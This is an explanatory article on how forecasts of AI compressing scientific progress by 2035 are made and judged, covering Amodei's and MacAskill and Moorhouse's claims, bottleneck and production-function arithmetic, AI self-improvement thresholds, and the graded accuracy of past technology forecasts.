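# Could AI be capable of compressing scientific progress by 2035? How such forecasts are made and judged

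## What is being forecast, and the three dates it involves

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), compressing scientific progress means making decades' worth of discoveries in a few years with the help of AI systems that can do research themselves. Some AI developers and researchers expect this soon after such systems exist, and the United States government has adopted a milder version as a target. The year 2035 is a convenient test date because the best-known versions of the claim were made in 2024 and 2025 and refer to a decade or less.

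A forecast "for 2035" can refer to when a company finishes building a system that can do the scientific work, when laboratories start using it routinely, or when science speeds up by a measurable amount. These three events can be years apart, and people who disagree about dates often have different events in mind.

### The claim in numbers

The best-known version of this claim is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) made a broader claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They think it "more likely than not" that, once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological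 progress, averaged over all fields, will happen in a decade or less.

The US government's figure is smaller. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into research through the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

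A compression factor puts these claims on one scale:

compression factor = years of progress at the old pace ÷ years in which people now make it

Amodei's figures give 50 ÷ 5 = 10 at the short end and 100 ÷ 10 = 10 at the long end. Pairing the ends the other way gives anything from 5 to 20, but he evidently means 10, because he also guesses that AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures give a minimum of 100 ÷ 10 = 10.

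Doubling productivity doubles the pace of progress only once the doubling is complete. If productivity climbs at a steady percentage rate to twice its present level over ten years, while money and staff stay the same, the decade yields 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 14.4, years of progress at the old pace. That is 1.4 times the progress that would have been made at the old pace. The Genesis Mission could therefore succeed completely and still deliver about 14 years of progress in the time in which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a hundred.

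A speed-up factor leaves out the length of the period it covers. Amodei can imagine 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a factor of at least 100, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, which is also a factor of 100. He reasons that experiments take a minimum time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, however well they plan.

A forecast of a century of progress also doesn't specify which sciences speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that medicine and particle physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology supply the progress. Their forecast would then be correct, but Amodei's would be wrong because it covers medicine.

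### When each clock starts

Only the Genesis Mission counts from a calendar date, and official descriptions of its goal differ. The executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains neither a doubling target nor a ten-year limit. The doubling comes from a Department of Energy release of the same day, 24 November 2025. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), includes the ten years but gives no figure, only an intention to "dramatically expand" the productivity of federal research. Scientific American quoted another version, in which "American research and innovation" is to double. By June 2026 the Mission's director, Darío Gil, was applying the doubling to the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", as reported in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming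 decade* (2026). A sum that large must include private companies' research as well as the government's.

The deadline falls in November 2035 if counted from the launch, or in mid-2036 if counted from Gil's restatement. The bigger problem is that the Department's release gives no measure of productivity and no baseline. The order requires the Secretary of Energy to report every year, with the first report due by 24 November 2026, on topics such as the state of the computing platform, its users, publications and prototypes. But a count of publications does not measure whether research produces twice as much per dollar as it used to.

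Amodei counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", whenever that happens. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he then set the question aside. He did once date the results themselves, at 7 to 12 years from the time of writing, or 2031 to 2036, but that assumed an aggressive timeline for the AI.

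The expected start has since moved. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further out. Soon afterwards, he gave odds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. According to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026), he gave a 90% chance of reaching the country of geniuses within ten years and thought it might take only one to three. Powerful AI in 2027 would put the end of the compressed century between 2032 and 2037. Powerful AI in 2036, the end of his ten-year range, would put it between 2041 and 2046, so 2035 would be too early to judge his forecast.

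MacAskill and Moorhouse start counting when AI systems can collectively do almost all the research-relevant thinking that humans do. Writing in March 2025, they considered this likely within two decades and possible well within one. They ask readers to picture everything the world would have discovered by 2125 arriving within ten years. Those ten years would end in 2035 only if they began in 2025. If the systems arrive as late as 2045, the decade runs to 2055. Forethought's summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out", which would put the end of the ten years in the late 2030s.

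Amodei returned to the timing on 30 June 2026 at Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026), a livestreamed event on AI for science. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic translation of an article from the US magazine Fast Company, he did not expect the large effect on biology and other sciences in the next two years, and said that it might come in a decade, around 2036.

This is a journalist's paraphrase in translation, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei said. It also doesn't make clear whether he meant that the compression would begin or be complete in 2036. Completion by then would match the late end of the range he gave in 2024, while a beginning would be much later than his other 2026 statements suggest. Three months before the event, Anthropic claimed in *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) that it was seeing the "early stages" of the compression, and pointed to AI's help with proofs and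 with analyses that once took whole teams. Those are examples of useful work, but nobody has derived a compression factor from them.

Another speaker at the event, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, thought AI could cut the time needed to develop a chosen drug candidate from 12 years to seven or eight. That would make development of a single drug about 1.6 times as fast. It neither confirms nor refutes a tenfold speed-up for the whole field, because a field can also progress faster by running many more projects at once.

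### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, names the three events. Capability existence is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The year this happens is the capability date. Operational deployment comes when people have built the ability into widely used products or routines, before any broad effect on society. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects areas such as productivity, labour markets or national security. For compressed science, the relevant effect is a faster pace of discovery.

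Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the RAND text. The human researchers supplied outlines, checked the facts and revised the drafts, and they caught wrong publication years and references to papers that did not exist. This is a good reason to trace the report's figures to their original sources. It matters less for the three stages, because anyone can test that distinction on an example.

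Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right. Amodei drew a similar distinction in the Patel interview, according to Infobae, describing one exponential curve for what the models can do and another, slightly behind it, for their spread through the economy. He expects the gap to last a few years, not decades.

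Whether a forecast for 2035 comes true can depend on which of the three dates it refers to. Suppose that a company finishes a system in 2030 that can do a scientist's work, that most laboratories use it by 2033, and that statisticians can first show in 2037 that science is moving faster.

| Forecast | Verdict at the end of 2035 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system able to do a scientist's work will exist by 2035 | True | The company built it in 2030 |
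| Most laboratories will use such a system by 2035 | True | They do so from 2033 |
| AI will have measurably sped up science by 2035 | False | The speed-up shows in 2037 |
| AI will have delivered a century of progress by 2035 | False | Science has not yet measurably sped up |
| A century of progress will follow within ten years of such a system | Undecided | The ten years run to 2040 |

Although still undecided, the forecast is unlikely to come true if science keeps its old pace until 2037. Science would then have made seven years of progress in the first seven years and would need another 93 in the remaining three, which is 31 times the old pace. A tenfold speed-up beginning in 2037 would give only 37 years of progress by 2040 and would complete the century of progress in 2046. A forecaster could therefore get both the capability date and the speed-up factor exactly right and still be wrong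 about the completion date by six years.

The deployment lag is the time between the capability date and the point when AI is used widely enough to produce a given effect. Here, general use takes three years, and the effect on science takes another four to become measurable. A forecaster has to estimate both to predict when science will speed up.

### Which system the forecast is about

Capability forecasts also differ in which ability they predict. The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but forecasters set the threshold differently. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's founding charter. They note that others compare AI with a well-educated adult on psychological tests. On one such scale,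 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57%.

Surveys of AI researchers use two stricter terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that every occupation could be fully automated. Respondents place the two decades apart, even though the terms sound similar.

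Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. A company cannot meet this definition just by building a highly capable system, because the world also has to change. Comparing a forecast date for transformative AI with one for AGI therefore means comparing an effect with a possible cause.

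Another of Karnofsky's targets, the "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" from 2021, is the closest to compressed science. Sarma and colleagues class it with definitions based on automating research itself, which require AI that can do new science at or above the level of a human expert, from forming the hypothesis to designing and carrying out the experiment. Such a system might be poor at most other jobs, and a system that does most of the paid work in an economy, and so counts as AGI on the economic definition, might never have a good research idea. An AGI date is therefore a doubtful proxy for the date when AI can automate research.

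### Making "could exist by 2035" testable

The claim that AI "could" be capable of compressing scientific progress by 2035 can hardly be wrong, since almost anything "could" exist by then. A forecaster has to replace "could" with a probability and supply resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the event has occurred. For a research system, that rule needs four things.

A forecast of AI capability needs a specific task, such as taking an open question in molecular biology from hypothesis to finished result, because "doing science" is too vague. It needs a standard of comparison, because matching a first-year doctoral student is far easier than matching the best group in the field. It needs a cost limit, because a system that spends a billion dollars on a result that a university group could get for a million shows that the result is possible but will not compress scientific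 progress. It also needs a judge with access to the system and no stake in the answer.

A workable question might then be whether, before 1 January 2036, an AI system will produce results on 20 unpublished research questions in molecular biology that are rated at least as highly as those of established university groups, at no more than the groups' own cost. A panel of independent specialists would rate the results without knowing who produced them. People would instruct the system once and could handle equipment as it directs. Every number here is open to objection, but people who disagree about the answer would be answering the same question.

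The hardest part is judging whether the capability date has arrived. A company may reach the capability without telling anyone, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can settle whether a system has the broad, real-world abilities that matter most, so the world may learn the date only after it has passed. A question precise enough for outsiders to check also tends to cover less than the idea behind it, and a narrower target is usually easier to meet.

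Forecasters usually answer such a question with a cumulative probability rather than a single year. This is the chance that the event has happened by a given date, so it never falls as the date moves later. Amodei's 90% within ten years is an example. The median year is the year this probability reaches 50%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a capable system a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, 40% by 2038, 50% by 2045, and 80% of ever arriving. Her median year is 2045. A headline citing that year would lead readers to think she has ruled out 2035, even though she gives a 30% chance of arrival by then.

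Some forecasters report their median on the assumption that the event does happen at some point. This is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event given another. The invented forecaster would divide each of her figures by 0.8. Her 40% for 2038 becomes 50%, so her conditional median is 2038, seven years before her unconditional median, although both use the same underlying probabilities.

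Conditional forecasts also connect the stages. For a speed-up that depends on such a system:

P(faster science by 2035) = P(capable system by 2035) × P(faster science by 2035, given a capable system by 2035)

Say the forecaster sees a 30% chance that the system will be built by 2035, and a 20% chance that a system built by then will also have sped science up measurably by that date. The chance of both is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. She can expect a machine scientist to arrive eventually, and think it could well arrive by 2035, but still consider measurably faster science by that year very unlikely.

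## How capable AI would have to be to speed science tenfold

Forecasters have to decide what AI must be able to do to speed up science tenfold before they can estimate when it will arrive. Software alone may never make every science ten times as fast, because part of research is waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover.

Amodei's threshold is "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment. Millions of copies can run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated this definition in his 2026 essay.

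These are all properties of the AI. Whether science speeds up tenfold also depends on how much of a research project such a system can accelerate, which depends partly on the science.

### The bottleneck formula

Take a research project that lasts one unit of time from question to result. Let f be the share of that time that AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster that share runs. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the part that AI speeds up now takes f/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives:

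speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors, and the same formula applies to a research project. If AI does half of a project 100 times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If it does nine tenths of the project at that speed, the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. For a tenfold speed-up, the share of the project AI does at that speed must be 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91.

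| Share of project time that AI speeds up (f) | Speed-up at s = 10 | Speed-up at s = 100 | Ceiling, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI speeds up a share f of a project's time, the whole project can go at most 1 / (1 − f) times as fast, so no amount of intelligence makes it ten times as fast while more than a tenth of its time stays as it was. At the low end of Amodei's range, an AI that works ten times as fast as people would have to speed up the entire project to make it ten times as fast. At the high end, 100 times human speed, it could leave 9% of the project untouched. Beyond that, the share of the work AI can speed up matters more than its speed, since going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed lowers the necessary share only from 90.9% to 90.1%.

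f is easy to overestimate because it refers to elapsed time, not working hours. A biologist may spend most of her week reading, planning and analysing while her cultures grow. An AI that took over that work would free most of her week but barely shorten the project. The formula also describes a single project whose steps happen one after another, so it leaves out what a field gains by running more projects at once.

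### When thinking cannot replace experiments

Economists study the same problem with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. In a simple version for research, T is the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimental work, both measured relative to today:

progress = (a·T^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here, a is the weight of thinking, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking, laboratories raise their ratio of thinking to experiments by about σ per cent. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes T^a × E^(1 − a).

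Enough thinking can replace experiments entirely if σ is above one. If σ is below one, both inputs are essential, and progress hits a ceiling however much thinking AI supplies. That ceiling varies greatly. In the table, thinking and experiments have equal weight (a = 0.5), and the amount of experimental work is held constant.

| Elasticity (σ) | Progress with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling | Thinking needed for tenfold progress |
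|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times | No amount is enough |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times | About 220 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None | 100 times |
| 2 | 266 times | None | About 28 times |

At σ = 0.5 the production function becomes the bottleneck formula, with a in place of f and T in place of s. A strict sequence of steps is therefore a fairly severe case of poor substitution. At σ = 0.9 a tenfold speed-up is achievable even though experiments remain essential, so showing that σ is below one doesn't rule out such a speed-up.

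*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole US economy. In its model, production consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution well below one. The paper calls these tasks weak links. If a firm could do every task but one in infinite quantity, its output would still be no larger than the output of the remaining task. The same holds for the production of ideas.

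Jones and Tonetti build on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treated AI as a continuation of automation. They say the earlier model showed that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Their newer paper adds an estimate of how fast machines take over tasks from people.

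Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do, so productivity gains come from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of the private sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950.

In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, incomes become infinite around 2060, 25 years after 2035. Infinite incomes are a mathematical sign of runaway growth. Growth speeds up in both cases because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but runaway growth can't start until machines take over the last weak links.

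These figures are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary, and they measured which tasks had become automated by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Their results concern incomes, which can lag well behind discoveries. The model also bases its pace of automation on the past, so it is of little use to anyone who expects AI to take over research tasks much faster than computers took over office work. These limits don't undermine the point about the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

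There is little direct evidence on σ in research. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for capital and labour in general. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other in AI research, with inconclusive results.

### Amodei's limits and his case for tenfold

Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he calls the marginal return to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots, and he lists five things that can play the part of the planes:

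- **Slow experiments.** Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and a much cleverer AI would manage only slightly better.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments all slow things down.
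- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

He expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, but he thinks it will find ways around most of them over time. For example, AI might find ways to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

The first three limits constrain biology most, yet Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up there. He bases this on the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of the rest follows from these discoveries.

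He thinks more talent would lead to many more of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and unpromising at the start, so money wasn't the main constraint. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

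This is an experienced biologist's impression, and Amodei doesn't claim more for it. He doesn't count the discoveries or measure their contribution. His CRISPR example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because missing data, one of the limits he lists, may explain part of the 25-year delay. During those years, other laboratories were sequencing the genomes that helped to reveal what CRISPR does.

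Amodei's argument better explains how AI could speed up the discovery of tools than how it could turn them into treatments. For medicines, he relies on drugs becoming effective enough to test with fewer patients and in less time. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite objection, that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks.

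### How much research effort a fast century needs

Keeping up a tenfold pace for ten years is harder than reaching it once, because ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors showed in 2020 that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this finding as an elasticity. When an industry's technology improves by 1%, the amount of new progress the same researchers make rises by well under 1%, so the technology's growth rate falls unless more researchers join.

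In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this and for researchers getting in one another's way. They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year.

A rough check gives a similar number. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so a century of ordinary growth would multiply it by 1.04^100, or about 50. Making the same discoveries in a decade instead of a century takes ten times the effort at every stage, so effort would have to reach about 500 times today's level by the end of that decade, and higher because of crowding.

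Human researchers could never supply enough research effort to speed science tenfold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. When they wrote, the computing power for running AI was growing about 2.5 times a year, and each unit of it could do about ten times as much work as the year before, so the total work AI could do was growing about 25 times a year.

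Once AI matches the whole human research workforce, even much slower growth would be enough to speed science tenfold. In its conservative case, the paper assumes that AI research effort grows fivefold a year from that point, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. With no allowance for experiments, that would produce more than 300 years of progress. To account for experiments and equipment, the paper then raises the increase in effort needed for a century of progress to 10,000-fold, which is still about a thousand times smaller than the increase it projects.

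The efficiency figure comes largely from prices. Running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. This drop shows how fast a known ability gets cheaper, but not when AI will acquire the abilities of a researcher. Until it does, the growth rate applies to work that isn't yet research.

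The allowance for experiments is the weaker point. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that ten times more thinking can make up for slow experiments. Ten million times as much thinking only doubles the pace if σ is 0.5, as in the first row of the table above, but raises it about 130-fold if σ is 0.9. Their conclusion therefore requires that thinking can substitute for experiments fairly easily, at least in enough fields to lift the average.

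*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to this question. Economists think weak links seriously constrain growth, so vast amounts of cheap thinking don't impress them.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raise a different objection, that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work across the economy and only a small part from research. That would limit how much AI laboratories get, but not what it could do for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume only that a significant fraction of AI goes into research.

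### Ways around slow experiments

A hypothetical laboratory project shows what AI would have to achieve for the optimists' replies to hold. The project takes 100 weeks, with 20 spent on thinking and 80 on ten eight-week rounds of experiments. AI that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the total to 80.2 weeks, making the project about 1.25 times as fast.

Choosing better experiments helps most here. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that when experiments are scarce and thinking is plentiful, it makes sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing experiments and analysing the results. Amodei likewise expects AI to learn more from a first round of experiments, so the second can test the key questions directly. If two rounds could replace ten, the project would take 16.2 weeks, a 6.2-fold speed-up.

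Robotic laboratories could shorten each round. If half of every eight-week round is spent waiting for a technician or a machine, and robots working day and night remove that wait, the project takes 8.2 weeks, which is 12 times as fast as before. Robots can't shorten the other four weeks of each round, because the cells need that time.

Simulation would raise f by moving some rounds entirely onto a computer. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this promising in biochemistry and materials science, among other fields. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the measurements behind it, so it helps least where data are missing, which is often where the most interesting questions are.

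Running more projects in parallel increases the field's output without speeding up any single project. If AI shortens only the thinking time, the field can finish ten times as many projects a year by running about eight times as many at once. But each project still needs its full set of experiments, so the field also needs ten times the laboratory capacity. Progress is then limited by money, equipment and trained staff.

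Researchers cannot make two discoveries in parallel when one depends on the other. In a July 2026 report, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his report.

None of these replies alone would produce a tenfold speedup in the invented project unless the field could also pay for a huge expansion of its laboratories. To speed up experimental science tenfold, a system would therefore have to be excellent at choosing experiments and have a great deal of hardware to run them on.

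### When AI speeds up AI research

AI could also improve itself by finding better algorithms for the next generation of AI. This would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a first generation of AI researchers that doubles the performance of the next, which then manages an improvement of only 1.5 times, and so on until the burst of progress fades.

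Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI progress would accelerate by itself and when it would fade. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the amount of new improvement by more than 1%, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held constant. If the increase is exactly 1%, efficiency grows at a steady rate, and if it is less, the growth rate falls and progress fades.

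For AI research they rewrite this as a product of three elasticities:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and is about 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. One point separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

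Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the middle factor, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

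They concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But they think it is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The first half of that conclusion is fragile. The fourfold figure comes from staff reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But the threshold could also be too high. They cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Changing only that number in their formula raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below 9%. MacAskill and Moorhouse, using older software data, put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

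Even if AI starts to speed up AI research, the feedback loop may not last, because AI research also depends on slow experiments, namely trial training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

AI will also improve some parts of the process more than others. If the code that runs a model on its chips is 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. If two necessary processes use computing power and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the computing power used. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for this reason, and the arithmetic is the same as in the bottleneck formula.

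A feedback loop of this kind would mainly raise s. If f is 0.5, increasing the AI's speed from 100 to 10,000 times human speed raises the overall speed-up from 1.98 to 2.00. Amodei reasons similarly in a footnote. He expects AI to improve itself but thinks factors other than intelligence will limit the effect on other sciences.

The loop would do more for science if it produced AI that could take over new kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer. They can imagine solutions to old puzzles in mathematics and breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

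### Four fields compared

The value of f varies so much between fields that a single threshold for "science" hides most of the important differences. The values below are illustrative, chosen to fit the work in each field rather than measured. They describe a single project and assume that AI does its share 100 times as fast.

| Field | What still takes time | Illustrative f | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
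| Mathematics | People choosing problems and absorbing results | 0.98 | 34 |
| Software | Long test runs, trials with users | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| Chemistry | Reactions, purification, measurement | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Clinical medicine | Recruiting patients and observing the effects | 0.20 | 1.2 |

Mathematics comes closest to pure thinking. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI could go through thousands of attempts without waiting for anyone. Mathematicians still have to decide which questions are worth asking, and they need time to understand the answers. So f is close to one if progress means proofs, but lower if it means that people understand the results. Forecasters should state which they mean.

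Software is near the borderline for a tenfold speedup, and its f depends on the kind of program. A small tool takes minutes to test, but a new method for training AI may need weeks on thousands of chips. That lowers f for work on AI training, where the feedback loop depends on a high f.

In chemistry, whether AI can speed up research tenfold depends as much on the equipment as on the AI. If AI can speed up 60% of the research time (f = 0.6), the maximum overall speedup is 2.5 times. To raise f to 0.9, which a tenfold speedup requires, simulation or robots would have to speed up three quarters of the remaining time. The same AI could therefore reach tenfold in a laboratory with a hundred robots but fall short in a university department with two technicians.

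Clinical medicine is the hardest field to speed up tenfold. A trial has to last until the treatment has had time to work, which for many diseases takes years, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that. AI could still speed up the field by supplying better candidate treatments, so that fewer trials fail, and by finding early signs in blood or tissue that reliably predict the outcome. A tenfold gain would also need far more trials running at once, with the patients, doctors and hospitals to carry them out. Forecasters who say AI will be "capable" of compressing medical progress have to state whether they assume those will be available.

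## How well the arrival of technologies has been dated in advance

Studies that checked old technology forecasts found that between 14% and 76% came true. At least part of that range comes from differences in what graders counted as a success, so a hit rate means little unless the scoring rule is also given.

### Old forecasts, graded

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight technologists and futurists grade the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and reported the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016).

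Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds of up to five to one, equivalent to a probability of 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put every item on the main list above 83%, and that they were hugely overconfident.

Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so we cannot tell whether 45% is better than an informed guess. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", are also worded so loosely that almost any outcome would fit. The clearest result is that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication passed, while no other field did better than 50%.

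Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much higher hit rate. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally.

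The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65, which fits Albright's finding.

Several choices in the study probably raised the score. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too vague to grade. They published two years before the target date, so the graders had to use their judgement about systems that were nearly ready. They also didn't count technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had predicted. However, they could have lowered the score by turning statements such as "X is possible if research on Z succeeds" into "X will be available".

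The lowest figure comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast that named a year as correct only if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after that year. By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. The dates were as likely to be too early as too late. Of the nine forecast features tested, only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

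New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) appears to describe the same project. The graders used 2,016 documents to check whether the predicted events had happened, and they accepted only forecasts that specified a technology, event and time frame. That makes the grading more reliable, but the hit rate does not measure the accuracy of loosely worded forecasts, which are common.

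The table also includes a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, which Kott and Perconti cite. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
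| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | A tested system exists by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | Events with a stated year | Up to 10 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Events with a stated year | 11 or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 yes-or-no predictions | 30 | Outcome as predicted | 72% |

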